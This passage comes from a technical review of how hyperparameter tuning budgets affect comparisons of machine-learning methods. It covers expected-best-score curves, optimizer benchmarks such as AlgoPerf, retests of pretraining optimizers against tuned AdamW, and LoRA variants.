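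The number of trials B needs to overtake A also depends on whether results are summarized by the mean or the median. A has the higher median best score with six trials, but with seven, B has a 52% chance of having found its good setting, so its median rises to 92, against 90 for A. From 7 to 17 trials, B is more likely to win any one search, but A has the higher average, because B usually loses by ten points when it loses and wins by only two when it wins. Lourie, Cho and He (2023), in *Show Your Work with Confidence*, prefer the median because it is easier to interpret and estimate.

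In *Show Your Work*, Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019) proposed that researchers publish the curve of expected best scores, not only the final winner. In one of their examples, which has the same shape as the imaginary one, they ran 50 random trials each for logistic regression and a convolutional network that classified the sentiment of sentences. Logistic regression had the higher expected accuracy for budgets of up to about 10 trials, and the convolutional network did for larger budgets.

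### Estimating the curve from a finished search

Nobody knows F exactly, but a finished search of N trials provides an estimate of it, namely the fraction of the N scores that are y or lower. If s₁ to s_N are the scores sorted from lowest to highest, putting this fraction into the formula gives

estimate = Σ sᵢ · [(i/N)ⁿ − ((i − 1)/N)ⁿ]

Dodge and colleagues use this for any n up to N and make no claims about larger budgets. The trials must be independent, which rules out Bayesian optimization.

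*Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) proves that this estimate is too low on average for any n above 1, unless the scores don't vary. The formula amounts to simulating searches by drawing n times with replacement from the N trials, so a simulated search can draw a mediocre trial twice and miss the best one.

Method A shows the effect with N = n = 2, where the true expected best score is 87.5. If the two real trials score 80 and 90, a quarter of the simulated searches draw 80 both times, so the estimate is 87.5 even though the best real score was 90. Averaged over the four equally likely outcomes of the real search, the estimate is (90 + 87.5 + 87.5 + 80)/4 = 86.25. Tang and colleagues instead average the best score over all sets of n different trials. Over the same four outcomes, their estimate averages (90 + 90 + 90 + 80)/4 = 87.5, the true value.

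To test whether the bias matters, Tang and colleagues fitted smooth distributions to real tuning results for two classifiers of Reuters news articles, an LSTM and a simpler network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP), so that they knew the true curves. The LSTM was harder to tune but better after enough trials. With N = 25, the original estimate on average wrongly put the MLP ahead for n between 20 and 25. They also tested confidence intervals from the bootstrap, which resamples the finished trials. With N = 50, intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so only about 70% of the time by n = 20.

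Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021) replied in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*. They accepted the proof but pointed out that the unbiased estimate varies more from one search to the next. They took 100 real trials for each of two text classifiers and repeatedly drew 15 to 30 of them to imitate a smaller search. At n = N, the unbiased estimate ranked the two classifiers wrongly more often than the original estimate did. The unbiased estimate at n = N is the best score observed, so the result also counts against the common practice of comparing best scores.

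The choice of estimate matters less than the number of trials behind it. Lourie and colleagues returned to the Reuters data and drew two different samples of 25 trials per classifier. The LSTM overtook the MLP in only one of the samples, and the difference between the two kinds of estimate was much smaller than the difference between the samples. To address this, they draw a confidence band around the whole curve by computing upper and lower bounds that hold for all of F at once, then raising both to the nth power. They count evidence as strong where the bands of two methods do not overlap, and as weak where only one band excludes the other method's estimated curve.

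An experimenter can also avoid most of the bias by running many more trials than the largest budget on the plotted curve, because the bias is worst when the budget n is close to the number of trials run, N. In Dodge and colleagues' data, the competing estimates were very similar with 100 trials.

### Scoring an optimizer by how easily it tunes

In *Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning*, Teja S, Mai and colleagues (2020) applied expected-best curves to the dispute over adaptive optimizers. They define an optimizer as an update rule plus a probability distribution for sampling its hyperparameters. The distribution must be the same for every task, so that nobody can adapt it to a particular one.

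Since the inventors of Adam and SGD never published such distributions, Teja S and colleagues constructed them. They ran a wide random search on the tasks in DeepOBS, Schneider and colleagues' benchmark suite, and kept every setting that came within 20% of the best result. For most hyperparameters, they then fitted a simple distribution to the values in those settings. They did not count this preliminary search toward any optimizer's budget. Eight of the nine test tasks also came from DeepOBS, so the distributions suited those tasks better than they would a new problem.

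The nine tasks were four image-classification problems, two image-generating networks, character prediction on *War and Peace*, sentiment classification of IMDb film reviews, and an artificial quadratic function. The researchers trained many models for each optimizer and task, then used those models' scores to compute the expected best score at each budget.

One experiment compared tuning only Adam's learning rate with also tuning β₁, β₂ and ε. On all the classification tasks, tuning only the learning rate gave better average results up to a budget of 16 trials. With more trials, tuning all four hyperparameters did better on CIFAR-100, Fashion-MNIST and IMDb. Momentum SGD showed a similar pattern on the classification tasks. With few trials, fixing the momentum at 0.9 and the weight decay at 10⁻⁵ was better than tuning them.

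To compare optimizers across tasks, Teja S and colleagues divided each optimizer's expected best score at budget k by the best that any optimizer achieved on that task at k, then averaged over the tasks. Adam with only its learning rate tuned stayed close to the top at every budget. The SGD variants were about 20% below the top at the smallest budgets and still about 10% below at the largest, while fully tuned Adam narrowed its gap to 2 or 3%.

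They also proposed a single number for tunability, a weighted average of the best scores found after 1, 2, 3 and more trials. Putting all the weight on the last trial measures peak performance, and putting it all on the first measures performance without tuning. Their preferred version gives early trials more weight. On this measure, Adam with a tuned learning rate scored 85.9 on IMDb, against 80.5 for momentum SGD with a tuned decay schedule. On CIFAR-10, Adam scored lower, with 78.8 against 82.1.

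Teja S and colleagues favor Adam because its good settings are easy to find, though they accept that an SGD variant sometimes achieves the best score. On three of the tasks, Adam scored close to its best over a wider range of learning rates than momentum SGD did. On CIFAR-10 the ranges were about equally wide, and momentum SGD's best score was slightly higher. Wilson and colleagues had found adaptive methods no easier to tune, but they chose their learning-rate grids by hand for each problem, which removes much of the difficulty that Teja S and colleagues set out to measure.

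Two details limit the result. The search for the fully tuned Adam drew ε from values between 10⁻⁸ and 1, so it had little chance of finding the very large values at which Adam behaves like momentum SGD. Runs also ended once the validation loss had not improved for more than two epochs (passes through the training data), which may have hurt methods that improve slowly or need a late drop in the learning rate.

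### Fifteen optimizers at four budgets

Schmidt, Schneider and Hennig (2021), in *Descending through a Crowded Valley*, tested more optimizers at fewer budgets. They ran 15 popular optimizers, including SGD, momentum SGD, Nesterov momentum (NAG), RMSProp, Adam and several newer variants of Adam, on eight DeepOBS problems. The budgets were one run at the default settings and 25, 50 and 75 tuning runs. For the last 25 runs of the largest budget, they narrowed each search space to the region containing the best fifth of the earlier runs. They repeated everything with four learning-rate schedules and reran each winning setting with ten random seeds, for a total of 53,760 runs.

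No optimizer did best on all eight problems. NAG often beat Adam on image classification, RMSProp did consistently well on *War and Peace*, and some optimizers that did well elsewhere did badly on the image-generating networks. Individual rankings also changed with the budget and the schedule. Schmidt and colleagues could not identify a winner with statistical confidence, so they did not name one. They remark that the differences between optimizers resemble those from retuning one optimizer or rerunning it with new seeds.

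With a constant learning rate, tuning with a budget of 50 runs still improved the median result by about 3.4% over the defaults. The largest budget, combined with a schedule that warms up, holds and then lowers the learning rate, improved it by about 5.2%. But running several optimizers at their defaults and keeping the best did about as well as tuning a single one. This is plausible because the choice of optimizer then acts as another hyperparameter, and each default is a setting that someone has already found to work.

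These findings are compatible with those of Teja S and colleagues, because Adam can be the safest choice for a small budget without being the best on most problems. Schmidt and colleagues also found that Adam was a strong contender with good defaults. Their search varied Adam's learning rate, β₁ and β₂ but not ε, and they kept the batch size and the L2 regularization (a penalty on large parameters) at the values DeepOBS suggests. They tested no Transformers and nothing as large as ImageNet, so their results provide little evidence about whether a clear winner exists at that scale.

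### Is ease of tuning a merit or a nuisance?

Teja S and colleagues count ease of tuning as part of what makes an optimizer good. Choi and colleagues, who chose search spaces separately for each workload, asked how well each optimizer can perform when properly tuned.

One argument for counting the search budget is that an advantage appearing only after 500 trials doesn't help someone who can run only ten. Comparing peak scores also leaves out any preliminary experiments researchers need to find good hyperparameter ranges for each workload, and these should count as part of the tuning effort. Teja S and colleagues make this objection to Choi and colleagues' protocol, which they regard as a test of what happens with an effectively unlimited budget.

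A claim about generalization is about trained models. If a search misses momentum SGD's good settings, its results reflect the search rather than how well models trained with those settings would generalize. Ease of tuning also depends on the search space, not only on the update rule. In an appendix, Teja S and colleagues searched over momentum SGD's η and η/(1 − γ) instead of η and γ. With the same update rule, results improved at small budgets and worsened at large ones. Dahl and colleagues similarly report that adaptive baselines outscored non-adaptive ones on their benchmark largely because good search spaces for the non-adaptive ones were hard to construct. A better search space could remove such a disadvantage without any change to the optimizer. The work of finding one may also be needed only once, since later users can copy it.

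The second argument is stronger for deciding which method generalizes best, and the relevant budgets are those at which both curves have stopped rising. The first is stronger for advice on what to use, but that advice then applies to an optimizer and a search space together. However, a flat curve does not prove that tuning is finished. In the worked example, all five trials of method B score 80 in 59% of searches, and the curve for those searches is flat at 12 points below the score B can reach.

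### Equal trials, equal compute and equal effort

"The same budget" can mean the same number of trials, amount of computation or amount of human work, and a comparison that is fair by one measure can be unfair by another.

Giving each method the same number of trials is the easiest approach to arrange and fits the expected-best formula directly. It is misleading when a trial of one method takes more time or compute than a trial of the other. Method B takes the lead at 18 trials, but if each of its trials took three times as long as one of A's, reaching that point would take as long as 54 trials of A. Lourie and colleagues recommend multiplying the number of trials by the average time or compute per trial, which stretches the curve along the budget axis.

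Dodge and colleagues used training time in this way to compare three methods of representing words in a sentiment classifier. With less than two hours of computation, GloVe, a fixed table of word vectors, was best. Between about six hours and a day, adding ELMo, a pretrained language model, and keeping its parameters fixed worked better. With ten days, fine-tuning ELMo's parameters gave the best result. An earlier study had concluded that keeping them fixed was better, but this was true only for the middle range of budgets. The conversion does not always matter, since the pattern hardly changed when Teja S and colleagues recomputed their results with update steps as the budget.

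Human effort is the hardest to equalize because much of it goes unrecorded. Dahl and colleagues call measuring it nearly impossible. They imagine a researcher who tries 1,000 methods on a few workloads and reports that one worked "without much tuning", even though choosing among them was itself a form of tuning. Familiar methods also benefit from other people's work. Researchers have designed many network architectures while training with Adam, which helps explain why Adam's usual settings suit them.

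Methods should also be tuned for the same goal. Dahl and colleagues tuned AdamW on ResNet-50 for 186,666 steps and again for 233,333, with the learning-rate schedule fitted to each length. The median validation errors were almost the same, at 22.7% and 22.6%. A new optimizer tuned for speed could have appeared much faster than AdamW if compared with the longer run, even though AdamW could reach nearly the same error in 20% fewer steps.

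### How AlgoPerf makes tuning part of the entry

Dahl and colleagues designed AlgoPerf, a benchmark and competition for training algorithms, to prevent such disputes by fixing the tuning rules in advance. Entrants compete on how quickly they reach a set validation score on each of several workloads, using the same hardware. They can change the update rule, the learning-rate schedule, the regularization and the order of the data, but not the model. Only an entry's batch size may be specific to one workload.

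The competition had an external tuning track and a self-tuning track. For external tuning, entrants submitted either one search space for all workloads or a list of five settings. The organizers ran five trials per workload and recorded the time of the trial that reached the target fastest. They repeated this five times with different random seeds and took the median. This procedure rewards a good search space as much as a good update rule, because a wide space wastes most of the five trials. For self-tuning, each entry got a single run with three times the time limit, and any tuning during that run counted towards its time.

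An entry's final score depends on how often it comes close to the fastest entry across the workloads, and it gets no credit on a workload where it misses the target. The organizers also tested entries on modified versions of the workloads, which entrants could not tune for in advance. These measures limit the benefit of effort that only helps on a known problem, though they don't equalize how much effort entrants put in beforehand.

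*Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of the first competition, which had 18 entries from 10 teams and eight main workloads. Distributed Shampoo won the external-tuning track. It rescales gradients with matrices, whereas Adam uses a separate number for each parameter. On average, it trained about 28% faster than the baseline, a tuned NAdamW (NAdam with weight decay). Schedule-Free AdamW won the self-tuning track. It averages parameters during training instead of decaying the learning rate. It was about 8% faster than that track's baseline and was the only entry to beat it.

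Both winners succeeded mainly by being reliable. Distributed Shampoo was fastest on only two of the eight workloads, and on translation it took more than twice as long as the fastest entry. Five entries were fastest on at least one workload. The average speed-ups are rough because the calculation treats a missed target as if it had been reached just as time ran out.

Kasimbeg and colleagues also compared the tracks. On the seven workloads that both completed, the self-tuning winner with one trial was about 10% faster than the external-tuning baseline with five parallel trials. Distributed Shampoo, with its five trials, was about 24% faster than the self-tuning winner. By this measure, a good default setting can help more than five trials of an ordinary optimizer, but tuning a strong optimizer still helps.

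AlgoPerf measures how quickly an optimizer reaches a fixed validation score, so an optimizer that eventually reaches higher accuracy gets no credit for it. It has no separate test sets or shifted data. Its results are good evidence that tuning rules affect rankings, but they do not show which optimizer's models generalize best.

### One setting for nine workloads

*Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) describes the September 2026 results from an updated AlgoPerf. The update added a language-modelling workload, for a total of nine, and moved to newer hardware. It covers 13 entries in the self-tuning track, which now has a time limit 1.5 times that of external tuning. Apart from batch size, each entry had to use one fixed set of hyperparameters for click prediction, medical imaging, image classification, speech recognition, molecular chemistry,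 language modelling and translation.

A revised Schedule-Free AdamW came first with a score of 0.568 out of 1 and reached six of the nine targets. No entry reached the target for ResNet-50 on ImageNet. An entry labelled AdEMAMix came second with 0.519. AdEMAMix adds a second, slower average of past gradients to AdamW, but this entry phased in the slow average over 500,000 steps, far longer than any workload ran. The slow average therefore hardly took effect, and the entry was in practice a well-tuned AdamW. An entry that used the slow average as intended came twelfth.

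Muon's best entry reached four targets and came sixth. Its position depended partly on engineering and partly on how strict the targets were. Dividing Muon's matrix calculations among the processors, with the same hyperparameters, raised its score from 0.383 to 0.423. When the organizers relaxed every target by 12%, Muon rose to first place, so it had come close to the original targets on workloads where it scored nothing.

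To measure how much performance is lost by using one setting for every workload, Kasimbeg and colleagues ran 100 settings of each of four optimizers on all nine workloads. The fourth optimizer was single-worker DiLoCo, which runs AdamW for a number of steps and then takes a larger momentum step in their overall direction. They scored each run by dividing the time limit by the time needed to reach the target, so a score of 2 means reaching it in half the time allowed. For runs that missed the target, they extrapolated the time needed and gave a score of zero to any that would need more than twice the limit. The table shows the average score over the nine workloads for the best single setting and for the best setting chosen separately for each workload.

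| Optimizer | Best single setting | Best setting per workload | Share retained | Settings averaging 0.2 or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAdamW | 0.989 | 1.509 | 65.5% | 70% |
| Muon | 0.927 | 1.973 | 47.0% | 71% |
| DiLoCo | 0.786 | 1.279 | 61.4% | 1% |
| AdEMAMix | 0.583 | 1.403 | 41.5% | 85% |

In the same 100 runs per optimizer, NAdamW is ahead when one setting has to serve every workload, but Muon is clearly ahead when each workload gets its own setting. Muon loses more than half of its score under the self-tuning rule. Despite its sixth place, it may still be the fastest of the four for someone who can tune it.

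The ranking also depends on the number of trials. Kasimbeg and colleagues estimated the expected best score for budgets of 1 to 100 trials by repeatedly drawing subsets of the runs. DiLoCo led for budgets of up to about five trials, after which NAdamW and Muon overtook it. DiLoCo led at small budgets because its runs very rarely failed, but the search spaces differed greatly in width. DiLoCo's inner learning rate ranged only from 0.0003 to 0.001, while AdEMAMix's learning rate ranged from 0.00001 to 0.1. Much of DiLoCo's apparent ease of tuning may therefore reflect what the experimenters already knew about its good settings, and with a wider range it could have lost its lead at small budgets.

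## Retesting language-model training methods with fuller tuning

Most comparisons described so far used image classifiers or small text models. A trial with a language model takes much more compute, so researchers run fewer trials and often copy the baseline's hyperparameters from an earlier paper. Since 2025, several groups have repeated language-model comparisons with more tuning. Some retested methods for pretraining, which teaches a model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large body of text. Others retested methods for fine-tuning, which trains a pretrained model further on a narrower task.

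### How much faster than AdamW?

AdamW has long been the standard optimizer for pretraining. Papers that introduce alternatives have typically claimed that the new optimizer reaches the same loss 1.4 to 2 times as fast. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, tested ten alternatives and found that much of the claimed advantage came from comparing them with a poorly tuned AdamW.

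Many of those papers had trained AdamW on models of about 100 million parameters with a recipe taken from GPT-3, which sets the peak learning rate at 0.0006. Tuning the learning rate alone made this baseline up to twice as fast, so a new optimizer could show a twofold speedup over the recipe without being any better than a well-tuned AdamW. Soap, an optimizer that rescales gradients with matrices, was originally compared with a separately tuned AdamW baseline. Its claimed speedup of 1.4 times came closest to what Wen and colleagues measured.

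Tuning the baseline is not always enough for a fair comparison. The paper that introduced Sophia, another alternative to AdamW, also tuned AdamW's learning rate, but its software did not fully shuffle the training text, which lowered the learning rate at which AdamW worked best. With shuffled text, Sophia had no significant advantage over AdamW on models below half a billion parameters.

### Tuning eleven optimizers in three phases

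Wen and colleagues trained models of 130 million, 300 million, 520 million and 1.2 billion parameters. They varied the amount of training text in multiples of the Chinchilla ratio, a 2022 estimate that about 20 tokens per parameter makes the best use of a fixed amount of computation. The largest model was trained on about 24 billion tokens at the Chinchilla ratio and about 193 billion at eight times that ratio. Developers often train small models far beyond the Chinchilla ratio because small models are cheaper to run afterwards, so an optimizer that performs best only at that ratio may be of little use to them.

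In the first phase, they tuned every optimizer by coordinate descent in six combinations of model size and data ratio. They tried every value on a grid for one hyperparameter while holding the others at their current best, and kept a new value if it lowered the validation loss by more than 0.003. They repeated the passes until nothing improved. For AdamW, the hyperparameters were the learning rate, weight decay, warmup length, β₁, β₂, ε, batch size and the threshold for clipping large gradients.

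The second phase covered six more combinations but tuned only the hyperparameters whose best values had shifted with model size or data. For AdamW these were learning rate, warmup, weight decay and batch size, and for Muon only the learning rate. The third phase used a formula fitted to the best values from all twelve combinations to predict settings for the 1.2-billion-parameter model. For AdamW at that size and a data ratio of 1, the predicted settings gave a loss within 0.003 of the best found by a full first-phase search.

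Coordinate descent can stop at a setting that would improve only if two hyperparameters changed at once, and learning rate and batch size often form such a pair. The search is still much more thorough than copying a recipe, and every optimizer was tuned the same way.

The table shows the resulting losses for AdamW and Muon on C4, a collection of web text.

| Parameters | Data ratio | AdamW | Muon | Muon's lead |
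|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130 million | 1 | 3.529 | 3.464 | 0.065 |
| 130 million | 8 | 3.262 | 3.240 | 0.022 |
| 300 million | 1 | 3.264 | 3.224 | 0.040 |
| 300 million | 8 | 3.043 | 3.032 | 0.011 |
| 520 million | 1 | 3.110 | 3.073 | 0.037 |
| 520 million | 8 | 2.913 | 2.900 | 0.013 |

These leads are about as large as the effects of ordinary tuning. For the 300-million-parameter model at a ratio of 1, the search for AdamW began at a loss of 3.298. Doubling the warmup lowered it to 3.282, and then halving the batch size lowered it to 3.263. Together, the two changes reduced the loss by 0.035, nearly as much as switching from tuned AdamW to Muon. For the 130-million-parameter model at the same ratio, halving AdamW's best learning rate of 0.008 raised the loss by 0.021, doubling it raised the loss by 0.009, and quadrupling it ruined the run.

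Wen and colleagues converted a lead in loss into a speedup by fitting a curve of AdamW's loss against the number of training tokens, then using it to estimate how many tokens AdamW would need to match the other optimizer. A small lead can mean a sizeable speedup because the curve flattens as tokens increase. At 130 million parameters, AdamW's loss fell by only 0.060 when the data grew from 10 to 21 billion tokens. Muon's lead of 0.022 at 21 billion tokens is more than a third of that drop, so AdamW would need roughly 1.3 to 1.4 times as many tokens to match Muon's loss.

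No optimizer was more than about 1.4 times as fast as tuned AdamW. Optimizers that rescale gradients with matrices, such as Muon, Soap and Kron, were about 1.3 times as fast on the three smaller models, while those that rescale each parameter's gradient separately averaged less than 1.2 times. At 1.2 billion parameters and a data ratio of 8, the speedup of Muon and Soap fell to about 1.1, no better than that of NAdamW. The speedup also didn't improve results on ten standard benchmarks, where AdamW averaged 67.15, Muon 66.98 and NAdamW 66.70.

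### Beyond 1.2 billion parameters

The speedup shrinks as models grow, and it may vanish at the sizes that companies train. Wen and colleagues trained no models above 1.2 billion parameters, but they fitted a formula to 16 runs of AdamW and Muon that predicts loss from model size and amount of data. For 7 billion parameters and a data ratio of 1, the formula predicts a slightly higher loss for Muon than for AdamW.

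The prediction is weak evidence. For 7 billion parameters and 140 billion tokens, the two fitted formulas give about 2.571 for AdamW and 2.573 for Muon. The difference of 0.002 is smaller than either formula's typical error on the runs used to fit it (0.003 for AdamW and 0.005 for Muon), so the extrapolation supports a tie at most.

Moonshot AI pretrained Kimi K2, a very large language model, with a variant of Muon. This shows that Muon works at that scale, but we can't tell whether it is faster than AdamW without an equally tuned AdamW run for comparison.

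### Why optimizers need different weight decay

Experimenters often give every optimizer the same weight decay, usually 0.1. Wen and colleagues found that 0.1 was about right for AdamW, but Lion worked best at about 0.6 and Kron at about 0.5. Kron beat AdamW with a weight decay of about 0.5 but not with 0.1.

The update rules suggest why Lion differs. Leaving out gradient clipping, and writing λ for the weight decay, the two steps are

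AdamW: θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − η m̂ₜ / (√v̂ₜ + ε) − η λ θₜ₋₁

Lion: θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − η sign(cₜ) − η λ θₜ₋₁

Here cₜ is a weighted average of past and present gradients. Lion uses only its sign, so every parameter moves by the full η at every step, apart from the decay. AdamW usually moves a parameter by less than η, because gradients that keep changing sign cancel in m̂ₜ but not in v̂ₜ, which averages their squares. Lion therefore tends to need a smaller learning rate. Each step also shrinks the parameters by a fraction ηλ, so dividing η by six means multiplying λ by six to keep the same shrinkage. That would raise λ from AdamW's 0.1 to Lion's 0.6. Wen and colleagues measured the best values but not their cause, so this explanation is only plausible.

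### Why an early leader can finish behind

Wen and colleagues found that optimizers' loss curves can cross several times while the learning rate decays. Comparing optimizers partway through an expensive pretraining run may therefore give a different ranking from comparing them at the end.

One reason is that part of the loss during training is temporary. While the learning rate is high, noisy steps keep moving the parameters back and forth, which raises the loss. As the learning rate falls, the parameters settle and this part of the loss disappears. Suppose that shortly before the decay, optimizer X has a loss of 3.10, of which 0.08 comes from noise, and optimizer Y has a loss of 3.06, of which 0.01 comes from noise. If the decay removes only the loss due to noise, X finishes at 3.02 and Y at 3.05, even though Y had the lower loss before the decay.

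Hyperparameters can also speed up early training but make the final loss worse. In one of the experiments, changing only the weight decay made the loss fall faster at first but level off higher. An experimenter who tuned on short, unfinished runs would have chosen the wrong weight decay.

Comparing finished runs, each with a schedule fitted to its own length, avoids this problem, but the ranking still holds only for that length. Muon was the best optimizer at data ratios of 1 to 4, but Soap and Kron outperformed it at 8. At 16, Soap beat Muon on both the 130-million- and 300-million-parameter models.

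### A second benchmark with a different ranking

Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025), in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, asked the same question and ranked Muon lower. They trained 2,900 models in about 30,000 GPU hours, and the dense models had 124 to 720 million parameters. For each model size, batch size and optimizer, they tuned the settings at a training length close to the Chinchilla ratio and mostly reused them for other lengths. In the 720-million-parameter comparison, AdEMAMix and MARS performed best by a noticeable margin. MARS corrects each gradient with the change since the previous step, to reduce noise.

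Part of the disagreement about Muon arises because the name refers to different versions. The original Muon did not apply weight decay to all parameters. Semenov and colleagues also tested a version that does, called D-Muon, and it performed much better than the original at every size they compared. The version that Wen and colleagues tested applies weight decay in its matrix updates, so D-Muon is the closer match to it. With small batches, D-Muon was the best of all the optimizers in the shortest training runs, but AdEMAMix was best in longer ones.

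Wen and colleagues attribute most of the remaining difference to batch size. The most thoroughly tuned experiments in the other study used batches of about 16,000 and 131,000 tokens, whereas theirs used at least 400,000. Small batches give noisy gradients, and AdEMAMix and MARS reduce noise, so small batches should favor them.

This may be right about AdEMAMix, but the results for MARS contradict it. Semenov and colleagues found that MARS did poorly with batches of 16,000 tokens, improved greatly at 131,000 and rose to second place at 262,000. Batch size also doesn't explain the results at 720 million parameters, where AdEMAMix and MARS still led with batches of a million tokens.

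Wen and colleagues offer a second, more convincing explanation for that comparison. It used learning rates between 0.001 and 0.002 at 720 million parameters, carried over from smaller models and, for some optimizers, not retuned. Wen and colleagues' own sweeps at 520 million parameters found the best values between 0.004 and 0.008. They also tuned separate learning rates for Muon's matrices and for the embeddings, which represent individual tokens. Errors of this size matter, since doubling Soap's best learning rate was enough to reduce its lead over MARS.

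No one has directly tested either explanation. The two studies also used different text and sequence lengths (512 tokens against 4,096), so the best learning rates may really have differed. AdEMAMix was not among the eleven optimizers that Wen and colleagues tuned, so their results can't show whether it would have beaten Muon. Rerunning the 720-million-parameter comparison with every optimizer's learning rate swept up to 0.008 would resolve much of this uncertainty.

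Reusing settings across training lengths caused smaller errors too. When Semenov and colleagues retuned for training runs of 16.8 billion tokens instead of 2.1 billion, AdamW did better with β₂ = 0.999 than with the popular 0.95, and AdEMAMix needed a slower setting for its slow average. Soap and D-Muon also came closer to AdEMAMix.

### What validation loss shows about generalization

All these rankings use loss on held-out text, so a lower value means better prediction of new text. Semenov and colleagues took their held-out text from the same collection as their training text. Wen and colleagues used C4 text from outside their training mixture, but C4 is ordinary web text and differs at most mildly from what the models were trained on.

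The results barely test the claim that started the dispute over adaptive optimizers, that some generalize worse even when they fit the training data equally well. Optimizers can differ in this way only if there is a gap between training and validation performance. The longest run at 1.2 billion parameters used less than 5% of a corpus of about four trillion tokens, so training was unlikely to repeat much text. Training loss was therefore measured mostly on new text, which left little room for a gap. Wen and colleagues found that training and validation loss followed roughly the same trend for every optimizer. Their comparison measures how quickly each optimizer learns, and they found no sign that any optimizer generalized better than another at the same training loss.

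Validation loss also doesn't show how a model behaves on other tasks or on unusual data. On the smaller models, accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible sentence endings, rose as the loss fell. At 1.2 billion parameters, Muon had a lower loss but no better benchmark average. These results don't show whether Muon-trained models cope better with corrupted inputs.

### LoRA variants against plain LoRA

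Fine-tuning a large model by updating all its parameters takes a lot of memory. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, keeps each original weight matrix W fixed and learns a small correction to it:

W′ = W + (α/r) B A

If W has m rows and n columns, then B has m rows and r columns, and A has r rows and n columns. The rank r is small, and α is a scaling factor, not a learning rate. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, full fine-tuning updates about 16.8 million values, while LoRA with r = 16 trains about 131,000.

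Researchers have proposed many variants and reported large gains for them. The PiSSA paper claimed about 10% higher accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from starting A and B with the strongest components of W. The DoRA paper claimed a gain of 37.2% on commonsense reasoning from learning the size and direction of each update separately. The LoFT paper then claimed a further 40% over DoRA.

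In *Learning Rate Matters*, Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) checked how 64 papers on LoRA variants had tuned their hyperparameters. Of these, 46 reported results from a single fixed learning rate, and only one tuned learning rate, batch size and rank together. They then retested nine variants against plain LoRA on models from 0.6 to 13 billion parameters. They swept the learning rate for every combination of model and task, with four values per factor of ten across about three orders of magnitude, and varied the batch size and rank for some combinations.

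Their results for Gemma-3-1B, a small model from Google, show how a fixed learning rate can determine which method appears best. The table gives average accuracy on mathematics at rank 128 and batch size 64.

| Learning rate | LoRA | PiSSA | PiSSA's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 9.12% | 13.67% | 4.55 |
| 0.00011 | 15.65% | 19.52% | 3.87 |
| 0.0002 | 17.54% | 20.68% | 3.14 |
| 0.00036 | 19.73% | 20.59% | 0.86 |
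| 0.00063 | 20.46% | 19.11% | −1.35 |
| 0.0011 | 19.83% | 15.53% | −4.30 |

A comparison at a fixed learning rate of 0.00002 would show PiSSA improving accuracy by half, while one at 0.0011 would show it doing clear harm. When each method uses its own best learning rate, PiSSA leads by 0.22 points, much less than the variation between repeated runs, which had a standard deviation of nearly 0.8 points for each method.

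The other comparisons gave similar results, and plain LoRA was not always last. On Qwen3-0.6B, all ten methods peaked within 0.84 points of one another. The five methods tested on larger models peaked within 0.43 points of one another for mathematics and 1.75 for code on Llama-2-7B, and within 1.81 for mathematics on Llama-2-13B.

Some small differences may be real. In mathematics on Gemma-3-1B, PiSSA trailed LoRA by up to 1.67 points at low ranks and led slightly at high ones, while MiLoRA, which starts from the weakest components of W, showed the opposite pattern. A variant's advantage at one rank is therefore weak evidence about other ranks. Lee and colleagues mention that LoRA-One, which they did not test, was reported to gain about two points after a thorough learning-rate sweep. Their conclusion covers only the nine variants they chose.

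They explain the different learning rates by the curvature of the loss at the start of training. For a loss of ½κx², the gradient is κx, and a gradient step with learning rate η turns x into (1 − ηκ)x. If ηκ exceeds 2, each step overshoots the minimum by more than the last, and x diverges. So if the curvature κ is ten times higher, the largest usable learning rate is ten times lower. On Qwen3-0.6B, PiSSA began with about ten times the curvature of LoRA and needed a learning rate about ten times lower. The match is rougher for OLoRA and LoRA-GA, two other variants with special starting values, whose curvature was up to 100 times higher than LoRA's but whose best learning rate was only 18 times lower.

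### LoRA against full fine-tuning

Earlier work had found that LoRA trails full fine-tuning, especially on demanding programming and mathematics tasks. In September 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines published *LoRA Without Regret*, which compares the two methods using LoRA ranks from 1 to 512 and a separate learning-rate sweep for each condition. High-rank LoRA and full fine-tuning reached about the same loss on small and medium-sized instruction-following and reasoning datasets.

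The best learning rate for LoRA was about ten times that for full fine-tuning. A fit across 14 Llama and Qwen models gave a factor of 9.8. A comparison that used full fine-tuning's best learning rate for both methods would therefore badly understate LoRA's performance. In the Gemma results, LoRA scored 20.46% at its best learning rate but 13.23% at a tenth of that rate.

But tuning does not account for the whole of the earlier gap. Biderman and colleagues, who reported in 2024 that LoRA learns less than full fine-tuning, had found the same tenfold ratio in a sweep of their own, so a shared learning rate is an unlikely explanation for their result. Thinking Machines instead identified conditions under which LoRA really does fall behind:

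- The dataset contains more information than the adapter can store, in which case the loss starts to fall more slowly at a point that depends on the rank.
- The batch size is large. Raising the rank does not help here, which suggests that the cause is the product form BA and not a lack of parameters.
- The experimenter applies LoRA only to the attention layers, as the original LoRA paper recommended. Attention-only LoRA at rank 256 did worse than LoRA on the other main layers at rank 128, although both had about the same number of parameters.

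For reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores for its own answers, LoRA matched full fine-tuning even at rank 1. Thinking Machines attribute this to how little information the scores provide. Their mathematics experiment used about 10,000 problems with 32 answers each. If each score carries about one bit, the scores provide about 320,000 bits in total, while a rank-1 adapter for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model has three million parameters.

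Two training methods can reach equal loss on the task they were tuned for and still perform differently on other data. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* reports that LoRA adds strong new directions to the weight matrices that full fine-tuning does not. LoRA forgets less of the pretraining data overall, but the forgetting that does occur is largely due to these directions. Weakening them after training improved the model's predictions of pretraining text, with little harm to performance on the new task.

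### Does reinforcement learning generalize where supervised fine-tuning memorizes?

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a model learns to reproduce given answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own answers, and training raises the probability of those that earn a high reward. Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, using an 11-billion-parameter Llama model on a card game and a street-navigation task.

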